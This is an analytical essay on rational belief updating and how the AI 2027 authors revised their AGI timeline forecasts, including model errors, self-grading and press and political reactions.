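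Beliefs can also drift towards something the forecaster thinks will not happen. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, who ran the surveys of AI researchers. You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will pass a sign saying so after one mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and that it carries a small risk of catastrophe should likewise expect to become a little more worried. But if you pass the place where the sign would have been and suddenly put your chance of dying at 50%, you can't have believed your earlier numbers.

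A crowd's forecast moving towards one person's is unreliable evidence of that person's skill, although people often cite such movement to claim they were ahead of the crowd. Lewis imagines ten questions to which a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% and one person gives 99%. Nine of the events happen. On those nine questions, the crowd moves towards the bold forecaster, who looks prescient each time. Yet the bold forecaster's Brier score is about 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because of the one event that did not happen.

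### A test for too much movement

The size of a forecaster's revisions is more informative than their direction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of revisions that doesn't require knowing what the forecaster had learned. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability, with the fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should be getting surer of the answer.

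The proof is short. Let p be today's probability and q the next one, which nobody knows yet but which must average p. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen,

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The forecaster who started at 40% and expected to move to 25% or 54% passes, since both quantities come to about 0.021.

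If someone's probability goes from 50% to 30% and back twice, each change is 0.2, which squared is 0.04, so the total movement is 0.16. Uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so the four changes removed none of it. The excess movement comes entirely from the two returns to 50%, because each fall to 30% removed as much uncertainty as it added movement. The test in effect measures how often people drift back towards uncertainty.

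One such series proves nothing, because the two quantities need to match only on average, and good and bad news sometimes alternate by chance. Someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer should accumulate movement of 0.25 on average. Augenblick and Rabin prove that such a person has at most a 5% chance of exceeding a total of 5. They also prove a tighter limit of about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. A forecaster who swings by 20 percentage points each time would need 33 swings to exceed 1.31.

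A single series of forecasts cannot show that someone changed their forecast too little, either. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a tiny chance of making one each day. If he never does, an observer can correctly raise the probability of a win from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost zero.

The test has real statistical power when applied to many series of forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers had given for 291 geopolitical events. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and people who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too. Careless reporting is not a plausible explanation, because it would require a typical error of about 13 percentage points at a probability of 50%. But the volunteers were paid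 for taking part, not for accuracy, so they may have been less careful than professionals. Prices on a large sports-betting exchange showed an excess of only about 5%.

The test checks whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent over time, not whether they are correct. Someone who starts from a badly mistaken belief but revises it properly will usually pass.

Researchers have started using similar checks on AI. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether language models become entrenched in their beliefs as they reason about questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. It checks whether a model's current belief predicts its next change. A model that reliably becomes surer of whatever it already thought is giving its first impression too much weight. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses the same test alongside Augenblick and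 Rabin's.

### Why a list of median dates is not enough

AGI forecasters usually publish dates, and a series of dates is much harder to test than a series of probabilities. A swing from 1% to 99% and back is always large because probabilities must lie between 0% and 100%, but a ten-year swing in a forecast date may be large or small, depending on how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if we don't know how uncertain the forecaster was, any series of expected values could have come from a perfectly rational person.

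The squared changes in a forecast's mean date should add up, on average, to the fall in its variance (the square of the standard deviation). If the standard deviation starts at five years, the squared changes should total 25 on average by the time the date is known, which is equivalent to about six revisions of two years each. If it starts at 20 years, the total should average 400, or a hundred such revisions.

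Changes in a median are harder to judge, because a median doesn't have to stay the same on average even when the forecaster revises correctly. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, the median date moves later with each year that passes without it. Kokotajlo's published medians therefore cannot show by themselves whether he changed his mind too much. Forecasters who want others to be able to check their revisions could publish the probability of arrival by one fixed date, such as the end of 2035, each time they revise.

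### How good forecasters update

The best evidence on how accurate forecasters revise their forecasts comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Superforecasters, the top 2%, made an average of 5.1 forecasts per question and moved by 11 percentage points when they changed their minds, compared with two forecasts and 20 points for ordinary participants.

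Making small updates and updating often seem to help for different reasons. People who made small updates were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started out no better than others but improved as they took in more news. Re-entering the same number took effort but was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

Forecasters shouldn't simply shrink their revisions. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. About 65% of participants would have done better with larger revisions and only 25% with smaller ones. Training made people's updates more accurate and about 12% smaller, without telling them to make small updates. It did this by teaching them to start from how often similar events had happened before and to combine several sources.

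These results suggest that people move their forecasts too little, while Augenblick and Rabin's suggest that they move them too much. Both can be true because the recalculation scored only the last forecast on each question, whereas the movement test counts every reversal along the way. Someone can go back and forth for weeks and still end up less confident than the evidence warrants. When Atanasov and colleagues applied a version of the movement test, they also found too much movement on average, and only the people who made small updates moved about the right amount.

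The tournament is an imperfect guide to AGI forecasts. Half of its questions lasted 81 days or less, and most of the news about them was subtle. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, where the data arrive in a few very informative batches. News about AI can be subtle or very informative. A new benchmark score usually justifies a small change to a forecast, while the proof of a famous conjecture years earlier than expected may justify a very large one, at least in a forecast about mathematics.

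People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Participants overreacted to clues that pointed the right way less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. They treated very weak clues as if they were twice as strong. Prices in betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern, moving too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news meant little, and too little near the end, when the news meant more.

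People overreact when they follow a steady stream of weak clues about a distant event, as forecasters of transformative AI do. These forecasters might therefore do better by ignoring most product launches, but the same habit would make them too slow to change their forecasts when strong evidence came.

How a forecaster phrases the question also affects whether they react too little or too much to news. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told participants that a firm was either good, with its share price growing by 100 a month on average, or bad, with average growth of 0. They showed participants one month's growth and asked either for the probability that the firm was good or for its expected growth next month. Someone who thinks the firm is 70% likely to be good should expect growth of 70, so both questions have the same correct answer. Yet 61%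 of answers to the first question underreacted to the news, while 54% of answers to the second overreacted. In a fifth of the growth forecasts, people answered as if they were certain whether the firm was good or bad, and in another 12% they repeated the figure they had seen.

If forecasters treat AI in the same way, a strong year could raise their belief in fast progress too little and still bring their predicted dates forward too much. They could address this by estimating the chance of fast progress first and calculating the date from it. They would have to do the calculation, because Fan and colleagues found that showing people their own answers to the first question while they answered the second made little difference.

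### When the model was wrong

Bayes' rule distributes belief among possibilities that the forecaster has already thought of. Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories* describes this kind of learning as eliminating possibilities. Bayes' rule therefore gives no guidance to a forecaster who discovers a possibility they had missed.

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* uses the example of a person going to a cinema that might be showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. She may realise that it also matters how difficult the language is, which splits each possibility into two. Or she may realise that the film could be a drama, which adds a new possibility. One proposed rule, Reverse Bayesianism, would have her keep the ratios between her old probabilities, so if she thought German twice as likely as French, she should still think so.

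Suppose the forecaster with 40% on fast progress and 60% on slow realises that AI might begin to automate its own development, and gives this a 20% chance. Under Reverse Bayesianism, she would cut the other two to 32% and 48%, keeping their ratio at 2 to 3. But if she had expected slow progress because there were too few human researchers, the new possibility gives her a reason to doubt that particular argument, and the ratio should change. Steele and Stefánsson argue that no general rule can tell her which of her old beliefs to leave alone, because a new possibility can change how she understands all of them. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, agrees that philosophers have no satisfactory account.

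*Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes someone who abandons one belief after another, certain each time that the truth must be among the beliefs that remain. It then describes someone wiser, who suspects that she is missing something but does not know what. A forecaster could prepare for such unknown errors by reserving some probability for "my model is wrong".

Allowing even a small probability that a model is wrong makes a big difference to how forecasters respond to a surprise. Lifland and colleagues, for example, observed a speed-up in AI progress to which their model had given less than a 4% chance. Suppose forecasters in this position had been 90% sure of their model and thought such a speed-up would be 40% likely if the model was wrong. Seeing it would raise the chance that the model was wrong from 10% to about 53%. If they had been certain of the model, they could only have concluded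 that something unlikely had happened. The 40% is a guess, because nobody can say exactly what to expect from an error they haven't identified. The calculation shows when to start looking for the error, but not what the new forecast date should be.

Some revisions need no new evidence. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to cause one would exist by then. He soon noticed that these figures implied he would be about 92% confident that everything would be fine when faced with machines more capable than people. He did not expect to feel that confident, so he more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, the chance of it ever rising that much should have been less than 50%. He allows that he may have received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, but thinks he may simply have been wrong, in which case it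 is best to admit the mistake.

The rules for consistent belief can do harm when a forecaster corrects a large error. Someone who had put the risk at one in five million should have seen at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever raising it to 20%. If they now think it is 20%, the size of the jump is mostly a sign of how bad the old number was. They might be tempted to choose a lower number to make the change less embarrassing, but that would carry part of the mistake forward. They should report 20% and make clear that they are correcting an error rather than reacting to news, because the same error may have affected their other forecasts.

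## How did the authors of AI 2027 revise their forecast?

Since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues have replaced their forecasting model, paid critics who found mistakes in it, and moved their dates later and then earlier again. Unlike most forecasters, they have left enough of a record for outsiders to tell which revisions corrected an error and which responded to news.

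### What the team believed in April 2025

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. AI then advances to superintelligence over the year, with a Chinese rival some months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote two endings. In one, the race continues and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a slowdown lets people survive.

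The team's medians were later than the dates in AI 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the story roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one team member recalled that by then it was too late to move the whole story back a year. The team explained in a footnote on the front page that the scenario showed roughly their most likely date. They didn't put this in the main text until November 2025, after many readers had taken 2027 as a firm prediction.

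### Their medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project has published both men's past median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of this table applies the shift of about a year and a half from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
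| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

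The early figures are rough. Lifland inferred 2070 and 2050 from the 30% and 40% chances that Kokotajlo had once given to human-level AI by 2040. Kokotajlo's November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. Even so, both men clearly made their largest revisions before they published the scenario, moving their dates decades earlier. Their 2025 revisions, which the newspapers noticed, moved the dates later by under three years for Kokotajlo and about four for Lifland.

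Lifland was at first cautious about predicting that AI would come soon, because he suspected that people who work on AI safety tend to be those who already expect it to. He moved his forecast ten years earlier in July 2022, after AI did far better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than he and other forecasters had predicted. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. He credited the change mainly to the model that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were building, but suspected that he found it convincing because he had already seen signs that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains.

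### The first model and its critic

Lifland and Jurkovic's model had two versions. The simpler one extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon started at 15 minutes and doubled every 4.5 months. The forecasters guessed how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need, and allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. The other version estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering, and added time for the differences between the test and real work. With Lifland's inputs, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 in the first version and December 2028 in the second.

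In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The AI Futures Project published its full answer that December, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

Part of the dispute was about the shape of the curve. The forecasters had given a 45% weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If computing power grows steadily, and ignoring any help from AI, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

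4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

In less than four years, AI would therefore be able to do tasks of any length. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula, so an AI that could do only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025 would reach that point on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a less capable AI would be earlier on the curve, where growth is slower. This answers the nanosecond example, but it means users cannot test the model by changing one input at a time.

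The team also defended faster-than-exponential growth in principle, arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. Lifland now thinks he should have given such growth a probability above 45%. The argument is sound if such an AI will exist, but it does not show when growth will become faster than exponential, and the forecast date depends on that. Lifland tried to check the 10% figure by estimating how much harder long tasks are than short ones, without looking at what his estimates would imply. They implied that each doubling of the time horizon gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. No single percentage fits both ranges, but he found no better formula that was as simple.

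The critique was more damaging on the model's fit to past data. When titotal ran the model backwards from 2025, it implied that AI had once made researchers slower than they would have been with no AI at all. The cause was a coding error. Lifland put the speed-up from AI at 1.1 times in 2025 and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder existed, and the model had to fill in the values between. He had meant to interpolate only the extra speed, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, but the code used the whole figure. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the two methods give

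- as coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 times normal speed
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 times normal speed

Fixing this error alone made the median nine months later. The team admitted it would have found the mistake if it had run the model backwards before publishing.

titotal also discovered that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model. The team later found a separate error in the graph, which made time horizons rise too quickly in 2025. This mattered because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had cited new METR results as fitting the graph. The team replied that the results would have looked even better for them against the model's real central path. They were right about the direction: by early 2026, horizons had grown at 104% of the pace on that path but only 66% of the pace on the graph.

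The simpler version's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 with all the fixes suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 but rejected titotal's verdict that the model was bad, arguing that errors of this size are normal in a young field. That may be true, but readers had no way of knowing that a published date could move by 27 months without any news about AI.

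Lifland and titotal also disagreed about whether anyone should use such models. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong theory nor a good track record behind it. Lifland answered that someone choosing whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, and that ignoring the subject amounts to assuming AGI is far away. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but it does little to show that one model's estimate is more trustworthy than a simpler guess.

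### Why the December 2025 model gave later dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the team's first model with one that divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. AI first automates coding. It then develops what the team calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. Finally, it improves itself without human help, at a speed the model estimates. Each improvement in AI speeds up further research, but a shortage of computing power for experiments can limit this effect.

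With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth, the old model gave January 2027 as the date for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The team broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is automated | 2 years | Corrected errors and a new judgement |
| The leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | New projection |
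| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year | Factor previously left out |
| Other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year | Partly new evidence |

The largest item includes the correction of a mistake that nobody on the team had noticed. In the first model, if AI doubled the speed of research, progress stayed twice as fast forever, but in reality new ideas get harder to find. METR's time horizons also grew more slowly than the team had predicted, but that accounts for only about 0.6 of the five years. The later date therefore mostly doesn't reflect disappointing AI progress in 2025.

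Kokotajlo followed the model's forecast over his own intuition that automated coding could not be more than five years away, because he decided that the intuition was probably mistaken. He also mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates. He planned to revisit his forecast in one to three months and expected to bring it forward. Expecting a median to change can be consistent, since a median need not equal its expected future value, but he had knowingly left evidence out of the one he published.

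### Allowing for mistakes nobody has found

A forecaster who has just found several errors in a model should expect it to contain more. The team members all adjust their model's results in different ways to account for this.

In April 2025, Lifland chose 2030 for a superhuman coder, later than the median from either version of the model. Corrections to the model then moved its dates later, as he had guessed. In December he again moved the date for automated coding later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He allowed less for mistakes this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He thought the model's forecast of progress after automated coding was too slow because it left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

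Kokotajlo kept the model's median in December and widened the range around it. He put the chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 at 9% and the chance of still having no AGI in 2050 at 6%. Brendan Halstead, who joined the published forecasts in August 2026, found the model too confident. He lowered its probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

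Moving the date, as Lifland does, works only if the forecaster can guess whether undiscovered errors have made the forecast too early or too late. Lifland had a reason to choose later dates, because a simple model leaves out many things that could cause delays. But he had been right only once, and the evidence of 2026 pointed to earlier dates. Widening the range is safer, although anyone who looks only at the median will miss the change.

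A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast more certain. The team replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if the dates moved later, because the distribution has such a long tail of late dates. Augenblick and Rabin's test allows for such an increase in uncertainty.

### Earlier dates in 2026

In December, Kokotajlo had also listed what would change his forecast. If benchmark scores kept rising at the same pace, he would move to earlier dates, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would also take it as evidence for earlier dates if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and for later dates if it no more than doubled.

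By April 2026 the fast trends had continued, and Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold a year. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both also brought forward their median dates for an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

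Kokotajlo made this revision mainly in response to new evidence of a kind he had named beforehand. But he also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching the lower requirement takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, or a little over six months less at his new rate. His impression of one model may therefore explain as much as a third of the change.

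In December, Kokotajlo did not know whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 100 years almost three and a half years after it reached one month. Because of that uncertainty, the AI Futures Project added company revenue and the speed-up of programmers to its model in August.

The team gave most weight to the speed-up of programmers. Its simplest version of this method assumes that the extra speed, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate, so

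months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(target speed-up − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of two times, a target of 20 times and a doubling time of five months. On those figures, reaching the target takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Raising the target to 32 times, the figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The current speed-up matters more. If it were only 1.2 times, the top of the range in a METR study, the date would be a year later. If it were four times, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that spring, the date would be September 2027. METR thought its own figure was too low, and Kokotajlo's colleagues suspected that Anthropic's staff were exaggerating.

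The team found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They extended this relationship to the revenue they thought a company with an automated coder would have, allowing for growth to slow.

All three methods gave similar dates, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident in his forecast. The methods were less independent than they appeared, because all three used the same projections of computing power and staff, and the same people chose the inputs. The team admitted that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had looked at results from the simple calculation before settling on his figures for the speed-up.

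Three months later, Kokotajlo's extra confidence looked like a mistake. METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic implied the AI-driven speed-up that had been so unlikely under the model. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would make human AI researchers unnecessary before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that all of them now thought this would probably happen in 2027. They published quickly because they considered the news urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

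This revision rests on very little evidence, mainly one rough estimate from METR. If the November forecast proves right, the first model's original median of August 2027 will also look better than the corrected median of November 2029, even though the original was the result of a coding error.

### How they graded the scenario

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. Their overall figure was about 65%. In July they added a note that newer data suggested 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70–90%. Kokotajlo used this comparison as another forecasting method. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and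 at 60%, in early 2028.

The results behind the overall figure varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The AI Futures Project also found the race between American companies closer than in the story, with the leader zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

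The team's predictions of how people would react were less accurate. It said its biggest error was expecting public attention to AI to grow, since the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority. The team had seen no sign of this by August, though Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six or so it had predicted. A government that had planned around the scenario would have been roughly prepared for the technology, but it would also have prepared for a centralized Chinese project that did not yet exist.

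The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and its choices affected the grade. Seven of the 15 predictions in the February assessment were about computing power. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the first method, despite the lower grade, because it did not want computing power to dominate. In August it dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. It also dropped predictions about computing power that had mostly gone well, so it was not simply trying to raise its grade. The team then wondered whether it should have measured public attention differently, because AI seemed far more prominent than a year earlier. AI probably was more prominent, but few forecasters reconsider how they measured a prediction that came out right.

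In autumn 2025, the forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a more favorable outside assessment, putting progress about one month behind the scenario. Six months after publication, a one-month lag means progress at about 83% of the predicted pace, compared with the team's estimate of 65%. The team had not obviously graded itself leniently, though neither assessor had agreed on a scoring method in advance.

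The grade for AI's effect on research speed shows how fragile these figures can be. The effect was far behind schedule in both February and August, partly because the starting point had been wrong. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that it had made its early-2025 estimate before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Lowering that estimate made reality appear further behind the scenario. In November, after METR's new estimate, the team calculated that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this reversal must reflect real progress, but much of it could come from changes in how the team estimated an effect that nobody measures well.

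### When the question changed

In the August update, the team also changed all its forecasts to describe a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had implied that the dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but the members had not thought much about this, and some had assumed they did not.

Whether a forecast allows for a deliberate slowdown can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and a 25% chance that governments slow it enough to prevent AGI by then. The overall chance of AGI by that date is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. A forecaster who switched from reporting 45% to reporting 60% would seem to expect AGI sooner without having changed any belief about AI. The team's earlier medians may mix the two kinds of forecast, so small differences between them and the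 newer ones are hard to interpret.

The narrower forecast, which assumes no slowdown, is useful to the team, which was by then advising governments on how to slow AI down, because it shows what a slowdown would delay. But employers and pension funds need a forecast that accounts for any slowdown, and the team no longer publishes one.

The main milestone has also changed. It was a superhuman coder in April 2025, the slightly easier automated coder that December, and a superhuman AI researcher in November 2026. Each choice made sense as AI improved, but the changes make it difficult to follow one forecast over the whole period, except through the AGI medians.

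### What other forecasters could copy

The AI 2027 team paid critics $1,000 for corrections that moved a published median by more than two years. This was good value, and a government department or a company could offer similar rewards for finding errors in its own forecasts, ideally before it acts on them.

Forecasters could also easily copy the dated list of old estimates and the reasons for them, including the admissions that some reasons have been forgotten. Kokotajlo listed in advance the evidence that would change his mind, which is just as easy to copy and made the April revision much easier to trust. Publishing the model's result next to the forecaster's own figure lets readers see how much of a date comes from judgement.

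The grading needs three changes before others adopt it: an outsider should do the grading, the formula should be chosen before the results are known, and old predictions should stay in the total. When forecasters change a definition or a condition, they could answer both the old and new questions for at least one update, so that readers can see how much of the shift in the forecast came from that change.

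Most organisations could not build and maintain a model as large as the team's, but they may not need to. Kokotajlo's calculation from three numbers gives almost the same date as the full model. Anyone can repeat it with different values for the current speed-up to see how much the forecast depends on that number. Estimates of the speed-up from METR and Anthropic's staff range from just over one to four.

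## What does a missed or revised forecast cost in trust?

The AI 2027 team explained its new dates at length, but far more people probably saw the headlines than read the explanation. Some forecasters fear that episodes like this will lead the public and governments to ignore warnings about AI. Some evidence supports that fear, though most of it comes from research on weather forecasts.

### How newspapers reported the new dates

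In January 2026, the Irish Examiner carried a story saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Daily Mirror offered to reveal exactly how long humanity had left. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "Leading AI Doomsayer" who was rethinking the date of humanity's end. But the new model forecast when AI would automate coding and reach superintelligence, not when humanity would end. The Examiner's story mentioned this many paragraphs below its headline.

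The AI Futures Project published a correction after several newspapers compared an old most likely year with a new median and implied that the team had once been confident about 2027. Reporters had also mistaken Lifland's forecast for Kokotajlo's, because the team's website showed results from Lifland's inputs by default, which gave later dates. The team admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's figures first.

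Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, objected that AI 2027 needed a new name once its forecast moved to a later year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a myth. He added that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". This was much too confident, since Kokotajlo's later dates still left a 28% chance of AGI within that term. In 2025, Marcus had put AGI roughly 8 to 15 years away, so he and Kokotajlo disagreed less than his headline suggested.

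One of the scenario's authors has defended the title, arguing that no alternative would have attracted as much attention. That may be true, but the title also gave readers a date on which to declare the forecast wrong. Ord warned in his Forethought essay that most people treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects that when 2027 comes, some of them will dismiss the whole community of people worried about AI, including those who never named that year.

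### What officials said in 2025 and 2026

Some American officials had already cited slow progress as a reason to stop worrying before the team published its new model. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, to widespread disappointment, Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". But GPT-5 was roughly on trend, and one such model could not prove that notion wrong.

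David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote the same month, on different grounds, that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said that doomers had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models were performing about equally well and kept overtaking one another. He acknowledged that AI was improving strongly, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as adding that "this could change". *AI 2027* had not predicted a runaway leader until 2027, so a close race in 2025 was at most weak evidence against it.

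The administration's policy predates both men's arguments, so neither explains it. Slow progress gave officials a new argument for a position they already held. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

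A new model changed that position faster than any forecast had. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework that would largely have given AI companies free rein. GZERO Media reports that on 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an extraordinary ability to find weaknesses in software. Within a month, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, was describing a process in which companies would release such models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Officials presented this as a matter of national security and said much less about existential danger (Goldman, 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In June, the administration issued two directives, which *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets as a more cautious stance. The officials had reacted to AI only once they could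 see it, a habit Carlsmith had warned about.

In September a safety researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026) records the political response:

- Trump said he would not downplay concerns about AI, but complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.
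- Vance said the administration was concerned, but that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a Trojan horse".
- Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, wanted Congress to help slow development down.

Trump also called himself the "Hoax Buster", according to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. These accusations are about motive, so a forecaster with a perfect record would be just as open to them. Vance had already suggested in Paris that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors.

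The government nevertheless kept moving towards oversight. The White House announced measures two weeks after Trump's complaint, although Vance still preferred cooperation with the companies to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By mid-October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, was telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Officials' comments about the people who warn them are therefore a poor guide to what they will do.

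The AI 2027 team did not lose its audience either. Six months after the headlines about a delayed doomsday, it gave its next scenario first to a major news outlet, and Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the proposal respectfully. Nobody can tell how much more influence the team would have had if the first scenario had not included a date.

### Evidence from weather forecasts

Psychologists and economists have studied two failures in weather forecasting. A forecaster can change a forecast before the event or warn of an event that never comes. The AI 2027 team's revision was the first kind, because it came before 2027.

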